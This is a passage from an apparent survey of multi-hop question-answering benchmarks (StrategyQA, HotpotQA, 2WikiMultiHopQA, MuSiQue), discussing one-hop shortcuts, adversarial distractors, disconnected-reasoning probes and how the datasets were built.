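Because the correction doubles the score, it also doubles the random error. With 490 test questions, an accuracy of 66% has a margin of about four points either way, so k has a margin of about eight. The human score comes from 100 questions, so its k has a margin of about 13 points.

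A model can do better than chance on StrategyQA without taking the intended reasoning steps. For example, it could answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" by loosely associating ancient philosophers with the absence of electronics, without considering dates. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that asking for written reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by only five points on StrategyQA, compared with 70 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Much of this model's performance on StrategyQA evidently doesn't depend on written steps.

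### Several valid strategies for one question

Each StrategyQA question comes with one stored decomposition, but others may be just as good. Geva and colleagues had two workers break down each of 50 questions. The two followed the same path in 44 cases and different paths in five. In the last case, one of the two decompositions was explicit. This probably overstates how often people would agree on their own, because the decomposition writers had the question writer's facts as a guide. The test that produced the 87% human score is better evidence of agreement. The testers' explanations matched the stored strategy 86% of the time, although they had looked at the decomposition for only a few questions.

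Some alternative routes to an answer have fewer steps. One sample question on the dataset's website is "Are chinchillas cold-blooded?" The intended argument is that chinchillas are rodents, rodents are mammals and all mammals are warm-blooded. A model that has read that chinchillas are warm-blooded needs only that fact. Its answer is correct and its reasoning sound, but it has done no multi-step reasoning. It gets the same yes/no score as a model that worked through the full argument, and comparing its reasoning with the stored decomposition would wrongly penalise it.

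### Answers that are only "very likely"

Geva and colleagues tried to exclude questions of taste or definition, such as whether a hamburger is a sandwich. They accepted questions whose answer is "definitive or, at least, very likely". Their example is "Does wood conduct electricity?" The answer is no, even though damp wood can conduct it.

Some answers are still debatable under this standard. The stored answer to "Can one spot helium?" is no, because helium is a colourless, odourless and tasteless gas. But helium glows in a discharge lamp, and astronomers first detected it from its light in the Sun's spectrum. The stored answer to "Would Hades and Osiris hypothetically compete for real estate in the Underworld?" is yes, because one was the Greek god of the underworld and the other the Egyptian. A reader could just as reasonably say no, since the two gods belong to different underworlds.

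When the dataset's makers rechecked 100 answers with access to the web, they agreed with 94, disagreed with two, and found the other four ambiguous or impossible to settle. If that sample is typical, a careful reader who matched the dataset's answer on half of the unsettled questions would score about 96%. Gemma3-12B already scores 95.8%, so further gains would be hard to interpret. The facts in the prompt also help a model on disputed questions, because they show which reading the question writer intended.

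*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) describes two ways to handle such questions. Benchmark designers can find and discard them, or they can stop requiring a single answer. They can then accept any answer that trustworthy annotators support, as in SQuAD, or have the model predict how annotators' answers divide. Accepting several answers would not work for StrategyQA, because every yes or no reply would then be correct. The remaining options are to discard the question or collect enough votes to measure the split, but StrategyQA stores one answer per question.

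Errors in the answer key also distort scores more in a yes/no test. If StrategyQA lists "yes" for a question whose answer is "no", every model that gets the question wrong earns a point. A wrong name in HotpotQA's key usually earns no model a point, because a model that reasons badly is unlikely to produce that same name.

### Right answers from wrong arguments

A model can easily reach the correct yes/no answer through faulty reasoning. If it overestimates the depth of the Black Sea at 5,000 metres, or underestimates the reach of sunlight at ten metres, it will still conclude correctly that sunlight doesn't reach the bottom. In a HotpotQA chain question, by contrast, a mistake about the bridge entity usually leads to the wrong final answer.

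Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, measured how often Llama-2 7B, a weak model by current standards, reaches right answers on StrategyQA through unsound reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning for the questions, and GPT-4, given the stored facts, judged whether that reasoning was accurate and logical. The answer was right in 59% of the solutions, but GPT-4 found the reasoning valid in only 19% of those, or about 11% of all solutions.

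Guessing accounts for most of the difference. By the simple correction for guessing, a model with 59% accuracy answers 18% of questions correctly without guessing, which is about 31% of its right answers. GPT-4's figure is lower, at 19%. Some of that gap may be real, because a model can lean towards the right answer for a bad reason. GPT-4 may also have marked down arguments that used a different strategy from the one in the stored facts. Its verdicts agreed only moderately with the researchers' own on 100 arguments, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

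Human judges found a similar pattern in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024). They checked every step in 1,002 chains of thought that older models had written for StrategyQA and three other datasets, and only 200 chains were correct throughout. Factual claims were the main obstacle. 77.3% of the chains had at least one claim that the retrieved Wikipedia passages did not fully support, while 18.5% had a step that did not follow logically. The true number of sound chains is probably higher. When the researchers re-examined 40 of the unsupported steps, 21 were true, but the passages were irrelevant or insufficient to confirm them.

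Another experiment by Kawabata and Sugawara shows that a model can get better at judging reasoning with little change in its answer score. They trained a verifier, a model that picks the best of several solutions, and gave it five candidates per question. One had a right answer and a valid argument, two had right answers and invalid arguments, and two had wrong answers. As they replaced more of the verifier's training examples with solutions whose arguments GPT-4 had approved, it picked the valid argument more often, but it picked a right answer about as often as before.

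## Answering HotpotQA questions in one hop

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, exists to protect. It nominally takes two hops. A reader learns from the paragraph on the Lomako Forest Reserve that the animal is the bonobo, and from the paragraph on the bonobo that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. In the distractor setting, the other eight paragraphs describe nature reserves, islands, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana and a French commune. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the former name there without knowing which animal the reserve protects.

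Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* to argue that a question's wording alone cannot make it multi-hop. They measure how much of HotpotQA a model can answer without combining paragraphs.

### A model that reads one paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, to answer HotpotQA questions like this:

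1. The model reads the question together with a single paragraph. It picks the likeliest stretch of text as a candidate answer and computes four scores, for whether the answer is that stretch, "yes", "no", or missing from the paragraph.
2. It does the same for each of the other nine paragraphs, starting afresh each time.
3. It returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest "missing" score.

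The model reads each paragraph independently, so it cannot find an entity in one and then look it up in another. It still scored 67.08 F1 on the development set. The baseline from the HotpotQA paper had scored 58.99 on the test set, and the best system on the leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.76. *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports 68.65 for the same design with RoBERTa in place of BERT.

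Fewer than two-thirds of the questions may be single-hop despite these scores, because F1 gives partial credit and, as Min and colleagues concede, a model can do well by guessing between two or three candidates of the right type. The scores show that one-hop answering was possible, but not that the multi-hop systems of the day were doing it.

People can also answer HotpotQA questions in one hop. Min and colleagues gave 200 chain questions to graduate students in natural language processing. They used HotpotQA's own label, which covers every question that is not a comparison, including ones like the question about the Pittsburgh Pirates player known as "The Cobra". Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37 F1. A different group, who saw the same paragraphs except the gold one that does not contain the answer, scored 82.06. Some students will have already known some of the facts, which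 would have helped both groups. But they had not trained on 90,000 HotpotQA questions, so one-hop answers can't depend entirely on patterns that a model learns from the training set.

### Why one paragraph is often enough

Min and colleagues then read 100 chain questions from the development set, along with their paragraphs, and sorted them by what a reader needs.

| Category | Share | Example | What the reader can skip |
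|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? | Nothing, because the distractors mention several universities |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer in "Kiss and Tell" hold? | The film, because only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | The description, because the company has only one founder |
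| Single-hop | 8% | "When was Poison's album 'Shut Up, Make Love' released?" | The second paragraph, because one sentence settles it |
| Set aside | 4% | | (Wrong or ambiguous stored answer) |

A reader could therefore answer 69 of the 100 questions in one hop. Better distractors might make the first hop necessary for 35 of them, but the other 34 are answerable in one hop regardless of the surrounding paragraphs.

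The HotpotQA paper classed only 6% of its own sample as single-hop. That sample included comparison questions, but most of the difference from Min and colleagues' figure probably comes from the test used. The HotpotQA team seem to have asked whether a question draws on both paragraphs, as the Kaiser Ventures question does, while Min and colleagues asked whether a reader needs both to answer it.

In the weak-distractor cases, the single-paragraph model can usually find the answer from entity type, the kind of thing the question asks for. Min and colleagues tested this cue by cutting every question down to five words, starting from the question word. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", and the Radiohead question would become "When was the singer and". Most of the shortened questions leave out the topic, yet the model still scored 52.13 F1, more than three-quarters of its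 original score.

Comparison questions were much harder for it. Min and colleagues wrote rules that sorted them by the operation they require:

- 45% always need both paragraphs, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" The model scored 54.46 F1 on these.
- 36% may need both. For "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?", one paragraph would be enough if its subject were not a magazine. The model scored 56.16.
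- 17% need only one, such as "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" If Roth's paragraph places him elsewhere, the answer must be Childers. The model scored 70.54.

The rules could not place the other 2%. Since most comparison questions offer two possible answers, scores in the mid-50s are close to guessing.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the whole set. Comparison questions make up about 21% of the development set (Jiang and Bansal, 2019, *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*). If 27% of the chain questions and 45% of the comparison questions need both paragraphs, the total is 0.79 × 27% + 0.21 × 45%, or about 31%. Counting every comparison question that may need both raises it to 38%. By this estimate, about a third of HotpotQA's questions require a reader to combine the two gold paragraphs in the distractor setting, compared with the 92% that its creators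 judged to be multi-hop. The estimate could be off by several points because the chain figure comes from only 100 questions.

### Matching the words of the question

A second cue is word overlap. One HotpotQA question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended bridge is the Oberoi Group, which a single sentence describes as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi. That sentence shares so many words with the question that a model can find it without connecting the family to the company.

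In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) took this example from the development set and tested how common such cases are. Their models scored each sentence separately against the question and chose the one most likely to contain the answer.

| Dataset | Random sentence | Simple model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.4% | 45.4% | 57.2% |
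| WikiHop | 6.5% | 60.9% | 66.1% |
| SQuAD | 22.1% | 70.0% | 88.0% |

Few SQuAD questions need more than one sentence, so the models' accuracy on SQuAD gives an idea of what they can do when one sentence is enough. Their accuracy on HotpotQA is well below that, but the stronger model still found the right sentence for more than half the questions. Chen and Durrett conclude that more than half of HotpotQA questions do not need multi-hop reasoning. The test is lenient, though, because choosing a sentence is easier than choosing an answer, and Chen and Durrett acknowledge that some sentences contain several plausible answers that a reader needs other context to tell apart.

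They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine entities, drawn at random from the paragraphs, to each right answer. A model that saw only the question and the options chose correctly 68.01% of the time, while two models that also read the paragraphs managed 68.75% and 70.01%. Random options make the test easy to pass without reading, because often few of them are the right type of answer. HotpotQA isn't normally multiple-choice, so this result doesn't undermine its usual scores, but it shows a risk in converting it.

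Jiang and Bansal checked 50 chain questions by hand and found word-matching shortcuts in 26. To answer one of them as intended, a reader identifies Kasper Schmeichel's father as Peter Schmeichel, then finds what the football statistics body IFFHS voted him in 1992. But only one paragraph mentions a 1992 IFFHS vote, so a reader can search for those words and find "World's Best Goalkeeper" without identifying the father.

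In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that word-overlap shortcuts were common in a subset of about 4,600 HotpotQA questions but not in 2WikiMultiHopQA. 2WikiMultiHopQA was more prone to position bias, because its supporting facts tend to be in the first sentence of a paragraph. When Ho and colleagues added harmless sentences to each paragraph to disrupt this pattern, their model lost accuracy. It lost less if they had also trained it to identify the supporting facts and the chain of relations. In one comparison, exact match fell by 8.9% instead of 13.4%.

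### Adding harder distractors

If the distractors are too easy to rule out, the obvious fix is to use harder ones. Jiang and Bansal wrote a program, AddDoc, that builds them from the gold paragraph containing the answer. In one of their examples, the question is where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer has its headquarters. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and its headquarters are in Mumbai.

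1. The program copies the paragraph on Tata Consultancy Services and replaces the answer with a similar word, so that "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi".
2. It replaces the company's name with the title of an unrelated article, in this case "Valencia Street Circuit". Nothing now connects the fake paragraph to Warrier, so Mumbai is still the only right answer.
3. It puts the fake paragraph in place of one of the distractors, and adds the real article with the borrowed title. Otherwise a model could learn to ignore any paragraph whose title appears nowhere else.

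Jiang and Bansal added fake paragraphs to HotpotQA examples, so a model that only looks for the word "headquartered" finds several cities. They checked 50 examples and found no fake paragraph that contradicted the right answer. They compared a model with no special mechanism for multiple hops to one that attends to different parts of the question in two successive steps and learns to identify the bridge entity. They report exact match because the fake answers often share words with the real ones.

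| Model | Training | Ordinary questions | With fake paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | Ordinary | 42.32 | 26.67 |
| One-hop | With fake paragraphs | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Two-hop | Ordinary | 47.68 | 34.71 |
| Two-hop | With fake paragraphs | 45.71 | 40.72 |

When the one-hop model went wrong after ordinary training, its answer overlapped a fake paragraph in 96.3% of cases, which is good evidence that it had been matching words. Training on fake paragraphs recovered most of the lost performance. The models may have learned to check the first hop, but they may also have learned to spot fakes. The fake paragraph in this example describes a "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" with headquarters in "Delhi, Maharashtra", and anyone who knows that the circuit is a racetrack, or that Delhi isn't in Maharashtra, can reject it without considering Warrier.

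Min and colleagues looked for harder distractors among real Wikipedia paragraphs instead of using fake ones. For each question they took the 50 paragraphs with the highest tf-idf scores, ran their single-paragraph model on them, and kept the eight it ranked most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than 10% of these had been among the original distractors. In another version, they limited the 50 to paragraphs about the same type of entity as the gold paragraphs.

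| Distractors in the test | Trained on original distractors | Trained on adversarial distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Adversarial | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Adversarial, same entity type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The harder distractors cut the model's F1 by 20 points, or by 26 when they also matched on type. Retraining on adversarial distractors brought it back up to 60.10 and 58.42, respectively. This recovery is more informative than the one Jiang and Bansal saw, because the retrained model still reads each paragraph alone and so cannot have learned to combine paragraphs. Many questions must therefore have remained answerable in one hop despite the new distractors, and most of the initial drop came from the model's unfamiliarity with them.

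Min and colleagues suspect that the tf-idf search is the cause. The bonobo question is full of words about a nature reserve. Its first hop would be necessary only if the distractors included paragraphs about other animals with former names, but those paragraphs share hardly any words with the question.

Some questions can be answered in one hop whatever distractors are added. Jiang and Bansal give the example "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut?" The paragraph on *The Babadook* names its producers and identifies it as Kent's first film as director. A fake paragraph could mislead a careful reader only by contradicting the real one.

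### Searching all of Wikipedia

Another way to get harder distractors is to use all of Wikipedia, as in the full-wiki setting. Wikipedia covers many actresses with government positions, so the question about Corliss Archer may need both hops there. Min and colleagues' model scored only 38.40 F1 in this setting when it read the ten best matches from a tf-idf search.

Much of that drop comes from the search. The question about the reserve never mentions bonobos, and the search failed to return the paragraph about them. Reading 500 paragraphs instead of ten raised F1 only to 39.12. When Min and colleagues added the two gold paragraphs to the 500, F1 rose to 53.12. So about half of the 28-point drop from 67.08 to 39.12 came from giving the model more paragraphs to choose from, and the other half came from the search missing a paragraph the model needed.

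A score of 53.12 is surprisingly high for a model that cannot connect two paragraphs and is given 500 distractors. This suggests that adding more text does not force a model to reason in steps.

### Choosing or writing better questions

A dataset's makers can also discard the questions that a one-hop model answers. Lee and colleagues removed every development question on which their single-paragraph model scored above zero, leaving a "challenge set" of 1,653 of the 7,405 questions. The strongest published system they tested scored 73.30 F1 on the full set and 48.54 on the challenge set.

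That drop overstates how much the system had relied on answering in one hop. Like the original HotpotQA filter, this one keeps questions whose reference answers are wrong. If 4% of all questions have wrong reference answers, as in the sample Min and colleagues sorted, and the single-paragraph model failed on all of them, they would make up about 18% of the challenge set. The filter also discards comparison questions that need both paragraphs if the model guessed the answer.

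Jiang and Bansal advise against making the last sub-question too specific, because each extra detail gives a model another word to match. They recommend the question about Corliss Archer as an example to follow, since "What government position" contains little to match. Min and colleagues use the same question as their example of weak distractors. Both can be right, because a vague last step only helps if another paragraph mentions another government position. MuSiQue was later designed to control both the questions and the distractors, by composing questions from single-hop ones and filtering out those that a model can answer without connecting the steps.

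### Models that did not train on HotpotQA

Most general-purpose models in 2026 have had less chance than the fine-tuned systems of 2019 to learn this dataset's patterns, but there are exceptions. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) includes 1,000 HotpotQA questions in its reinforcement-learning data. However, it filters out questions that a single piece of evidence can answer and adds distractors that share entities, relations or answer types with the correct chain.

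Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, repeated some of the older tests on language models that had not been fine-tuned on HotpotQA. AddDoc's fake paragraphs no longer lowered scores. Llama-2-70B scored 53.9 F1 without them and 54.6 with them, and Mixtral scored 58.0 both times, so these models evidently do not just match words. But Llama-2-13B, which scored 68.7 on ordinary questions, still scored 44.2 when the experimenters removed the paragraph needed for the first hop. One-hop shortcuts therefore still help a model that has never trained on the set, as they helped the graduate students.

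Bhuiya and colleagues then built subtler distractors. One question asks for the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The researchers changed "home" to "playoff" in the first sub-question, and GPT-4 then wrote two connected paragraphs, one placing the team's playoff games at an invented Maple Leaf Arena and the other giving that arena 4,500 seats. A model that overlooks the changed word can follow a complete chain of reasoning to the wrong answer.

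| Model | Original F1 | F1 with false chains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4, two false paragraphs | 87.1 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4, four false paragraphs | 91.1 | 77.0 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 |

When all the false paragraphs concerned the second sub-question, they resembled the paragraph containing the answer but formed no chain. In this setting, the fine-tuned Longformer lost more F1 than in the others, while Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5 lost less. One would expect this difference if training on HotpotQA had taught Longformer to match words.

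These drops are weaker evidence of skipped hops than the AddDoc results were for the 2019 models, because a model can take both hops and get the first one wrong. For example, it might mistake a playoff arena for a home arena and then correctly look up its capacity. The false chains also seem to mislead newer models much less. Tao and colleagues tested three 2026 models on 300 of these questions, and they averaged 87.8%, compared with 81.2% on ordinary HotpotQA questions, although the two samples contained different questions.

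Newer models can still use the entity-type cue to answer a question without being able to identify the entity that links its two hops. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives an example in which a language model has to name the county of Mark Dismore's birthplace. From a paragraph describing Greenfield, Indiana, as the seat of Hancock County, the model correctly answered "Hancock County", but when asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. The paper's dataset counters this cue by adding false chains whose entities have the same types as the right ones. Those chains lowered exact match by 3.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5 points for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, while harder distractors lowered the single-paragraph BERT's F1 by 20 to 26 points. The questions and metrics differ, but stronger models seem to depend much less on type alone.

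The one-hop results still limit what a modern score on HotpotQA can show. Yun and colleagues report F1 scores of 79.98 for GPT-4o, 80.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are only about 11 to 14 points above the 67 to 69 scored by the two single-paragraph models, which cannot combine facts across paragraphs, though fine-tuning on the dataset's style of answer probably helped those older models. Any evidence that the newer models are better at combining facts has to come from that gap or from the third of the questions that need both paragraphs. Scores on those questions are also affected by wrong stored answers and by lucky guesses on comparison questions. To find out which right answers depended on both paragraphs, researchers have to remove a paragraph and ask again. When Tao and colleagues did this with the three 2026 models, most of the right answers stayed right.

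## Datasets composed from single-hop questions

Removing paragraphs can also show how much of a model's score depends on connecting them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* to measure what they call disconnected reasoning (DiRe), in which a model finds each piece of evidence separately and never connects the pieces.

One of their examples asks which country gained independence when the Cold War started. A reader learns that the Cold War began in 1947, looks for a country that became independent that year, and answers India. A disconnected model picks out the only sentence about the start of the Cold War and, separately, the only sentence that dates a country's independence. It gives the correct answer and supporting facts without comparing the two dates.

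### Measuring disconnected reasoning

The single-paragraph models of 2019 showed that a model can score well on HotpotQA without connecting facts. Trivedi and colleagues wanted to know how much of any given model's score could come from doing so. For a question with gold paragraphs A and B, their probe works like this:

1. Ask the question with all ten paragraphs and score the answer.
2. Remove A, ask again, and note the answer and the model's confidence in it.
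3. Put A back, remove B, and do the same.
4. Keep the more confident of these two answers and score it.
5. Count the lower of the scores from steps 1 and 4 as disconnected, and anything left over from step 1 as connected.

If a question has three gold paragraphs, they can be divided into two groups in three ways, and four can be divided in seven. The probe tries every division and uses the one on which the model scores best.

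XLNet, a 2019 language model, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points came from connected reasoning. The much simpler HotpotQA baseline scored 60.2 in the version tested, with roughly as many points from connected reasoning. By this measure, most of the improvement from the baseline to XLNet was in disconnected reasoning.

The true connected share is probably higher than 17.5 points. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe is unfair to a model that remembers the missing fact and properly connects it to the one it still has. The probe also counts it as disconnected reasoning when a model correctly guesses the answer to a comparison question with one paragraph missing.

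### Asking whether the evidence is enough

Trivedi and colleagues then changed the dataset to penalise disconnected reasoning. They turned each HotpotQA question into three versions with nine paragraphs each. Two each lack one of the two gold paragraphs, and the third lacks a random distractor. The model has to judge whether each version contains enough evidence. If it misjudges any of them, it scores zero for the question. Otherwise, it gets its usual score on the version with both gold paragraphs.

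If the Cold War sentence is missing, a disconnected model may instead use a sentence about a war that began in 1950. It will then classify the evidence as sufficient because it does not check whether the dates match.

To measure how well a model could still score through disconnected reasoning, the researchers trained XLNet on the probe itself. It reached 59.8 F1 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new ones. The three-version change also reduced disconnected reasoning more than Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs did. On a combined score for answers and supporting sentences, a model could still get 47 points through disconnected reasoning after the fake paragraphs were added, 36 after the three-version change and 33 after both.

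The new, stricter scoring rule doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers made three versions of each question that each lacked only a random distractor, and required a right answer to all three, XLNet's score barely fell. They also had crowd workers check 115 questions, and a distractor could replace a gold paragraph in only two.

Still, 40.7 points is a high score for a model that doesn't connect information between paragraphs. It can reach that score by learning to recognise each gold paragraph separately and checking that both are present. To prevent this, a dataset needs questions whose later steps make no sense without the earlier answers.

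### Questions from templates

In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated 192,606 questions by filling templates with facts from Wikidata. They named the dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA because it combines Wikidata with Wikipedia text.

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 86,979 | Who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*? |
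| Comparison | 57,989 | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? |
| Bridge-comparison | 40,160 | Which film has the director who was born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*? |
| Inference | 7,478 | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? |

For the compositional example, the program followed two Wikidata relations, from the film to its distributor, Summit Entertainment, and from the distributor to one of its founders, Bernd Eichinger. It kept such a question only if the film's paragraph mentioned the company but not the founder, and the company's paragraph mentioned the founder. It dropped questions where Wikidata listed more than one value for the first relation, such as two distributors.

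Inference questions replace two relations with one, using 28 rules such as "the mother's father is the maternal grandfather". The wording can hint at the bridge entity, as "maternal" points to the mother, so *ConRAG* (2026), which tests a search system on the dataset, slightly overstates the case in describing these questions as giving no hint of it. Some obvious rules were unusable. For example, Ho and colleagues could not infer nationality from the country of a person's birthplace, because most biographies state the nationality outright.

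Every question in Ho and colleagues' dataset comes with its chain of relations, written as triples such as (Abraham Lincoln, mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln). Researchers can therefore score whether a model recovers the links between facts as well as the sentences that contain them. An adapted version of the HotpotQA baseline scored 43.9 F1 on answers but reproduced the full chain for only about 1% of questions. Three graduate students each answered 100 questions, and the best of their three attempts at each question matched the stored chain only 64% of the time. Ho and colleagues suspect that the students often used a different name for the same person.

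The templates largely removed one shortcut, word overlap between a question and the text around its answer. Ho and colleagues (2023) took the five words on either side of each answer, ignored common words, and counted a shortcut if at least two of the remaining words, and at least 65% of them, also appeared in the question. They found this shortcut in 56 of 5,791 chain questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA (1%) and 151 of 715 in a HotpotQA sample (21%). A template question contains little more than a name and one or two relations, so it has few words to match.

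But the templates are also predictable. When Ho and colleagues trained a single-paragraph BERT on part of the data and tested it on the rest, it averaged 86.7 F1. They put the 154,878 questions it solved, or 80% of the total, in the training set, and drew all the development and test questions from the ones it failed. A single-paragraph model scored 55.9 F1 on the dataset, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA. Ho and colleagues cite this gap as evidence that many of their questions need several hops, but the evidence is weak because they had already excluded the questions easiest for such a model from the development and test sets.

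Some items are also wrong. The program checked that a name appeared in the paragraph but not that the paragraph stated the relation. For example, one paragraph describes Rakel Dink as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation but doesn't say that Hrant Dink was her husband. Ho and colleagues found mismatches between the text and Wikidata in eight of 100 training questions.

### Joining questions that already exist

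Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), who also developed the DiRe probe, built the multi-hop questions in *MuSiQue* by joining single-hop questions from existing datasets, and tested each part before using it.

They explain the aim with a simple calculation. Suppose a model answers each single-hop question correctly with probability p. If it works through all k hops, it succeeds with probability at most p^k. If it takes a shortcut and answers the last hop without the earlier results, it succeeds with some probability r, regardless of k. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, working through two hops succeeds up to 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the shortcut. With four hops it succeeds at most 66% of the time, so the shortcut is better. Adding hops therefore encourages shortcuts unless the designers also keep r low.

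One finished question is "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The procedure for building it goes like this:

1. **Collect.** The researchers pooled single-hop questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD. They discarded questions that none of five trained models could answer even partly, since these probably contained errors.
2. **Pair.** A program looked for a question whose answer appears in another question. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and another question asks "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" Three automatic checks confirmed that both names refer to the same person.
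3. **Test the first part.** Two models tried to answer "Who was the first President of Namibia?" without its paragraph. If their average F1 was 0.5 or more, the program rejected the question as answerable from memory.
4. **Test the second part.** Two models tried to answer "Who succeeded ___?", with the name hidden, from the right paragraph and nine distractors. The program rejected the question if they did too well. Only 26.5% of second parts survived, compared with 74.5% of first parts.
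5. **Add distractors.** For each question, the program assembled 20 paragraphs. It searched for the distractors with the text of both questions, leaving out "Sam Nujoma", and took them only from paragraphs that had their own single-hop questions.
6. **Write.** A crowd worker confirmed that the two questions were about the same Nujoma and merged them into one. Workers rejected 8% of pairs at this point.
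7. **Make an unanswerable twin.** The program picked one of the two parts at random and removed every paragraph containing its answer. If it picked the first part, no paragraph would mention Nujoma. The wording of the question stays the same, but the right response is now that the text does not answer it.

The program also linked pairs into longer questions. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" has three hops, from Giles to Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. Other questions have branches. One asks when the first McDonald's opened in England, but it describes McDonald's as the namesake of "McDonaldization" and England as the country where Horndean is located, so a reader has to identify both before taking the last step.

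The finished set has 24,814 answerable questions with two to four hops, and the same number of unanswerable twins.

### Did the filters work?

Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, training models on about 20,000 questions from each. The same group of crowd workers answered 125 questions from each dataset. All scores are F1.

| Who answered | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
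|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees the paragraphs but not the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that sees the question but not the paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Model trained on the DiRe probe | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

MuSiQue is much harder to answer with a shortcut, and it is also harder for models that can connect paragraphs. The best of these models scored 79.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, about three points below people, and 49.8 on MuSiQue, about 28 points below people.

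Surprisingly, a model that never saw the question scored 50.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. About half of that dataset's questions compare two things, so a model that can identify the gold paragraphs has few candidate answers to choose from. This model identified them with an F1 of 92.0. On MuSiQue, its F1 for the same task was 0 because every distractor was a gold paragraph for some other question.

In relative terms, however, MuSiQue does no better than 2WikiMultiHopQA. The model that Trivedi and colleagues used for the DiRe probe kept 80% of its ordinary score on both datasets, falling from 47.3 to 37.8 on MuSiQue and from 79.5 to 63.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. People score 40 points above the probe result on MuSiQue and 20 points above it on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so MuSiQue leaves more room for a model that connects facts to outscore one that doesn't.

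The researchers also rebuilt the dataset without some of the safeguards.

| Version of MuSiQue | One paragraph | Paragraphs, no question | All paragraphs and the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without testing the parts (steps 3 and 4) | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| With a random split into training and test sets | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

Models that saw every paragraph scored 10.3 points higher than models that saw only one, but the gap was just 1.4 points when the tests in steps 3 and 4 were left out. Splitting the data at random weakened the dataset even more. One single-hop question can appear in up to 100 multi-hop questions, so under a random split a model will have seen many of the test answers in training. In the released version, the training set shares no single-hop question, answer or gold paragraph with the other two sets.

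Results by number of hops suggest that some models still took shortcuts. A model that split each question into parts and answered them in turn scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop, falling as the p^k formula predicts. A model that read everything at once scored about 42 whatever the number of hops. One would expect a constant score from a model that skips to the last hop, although other differences between the groups of questions could also produce it.

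Pairing each question with an unanswerable version makes the test much stricter, because a model gets credit only if it judges both versions correctly. The one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on the test set, and the best multi-hop model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8. Some of these losses may come from wrong labels. One of the researchers judged 50 of the items by hand and disagreed with the dataset's label on five. If all five labels were wrong, up to a fifth of the pairs could contain an error, and even a perfect reader would get no credit for those pairs.

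The filters also guarantee only that the models of 2021 could not skip a step. Longformer, the model used for the tests, could not answer the first parts of the remaining questions from memory. GPT-5 gets a quarter of MuSiQue questions exactly right without any text, and experiments that remove evidence suggest how much other current models depend on that evidence.

### Computed answers

MuSiQue's distractors individually resemble the gold paragraphs, but nothing ensures that they connect to each other. Bhuiya and colleagues instead construct false chains, in which each false first step leads to a false second step.

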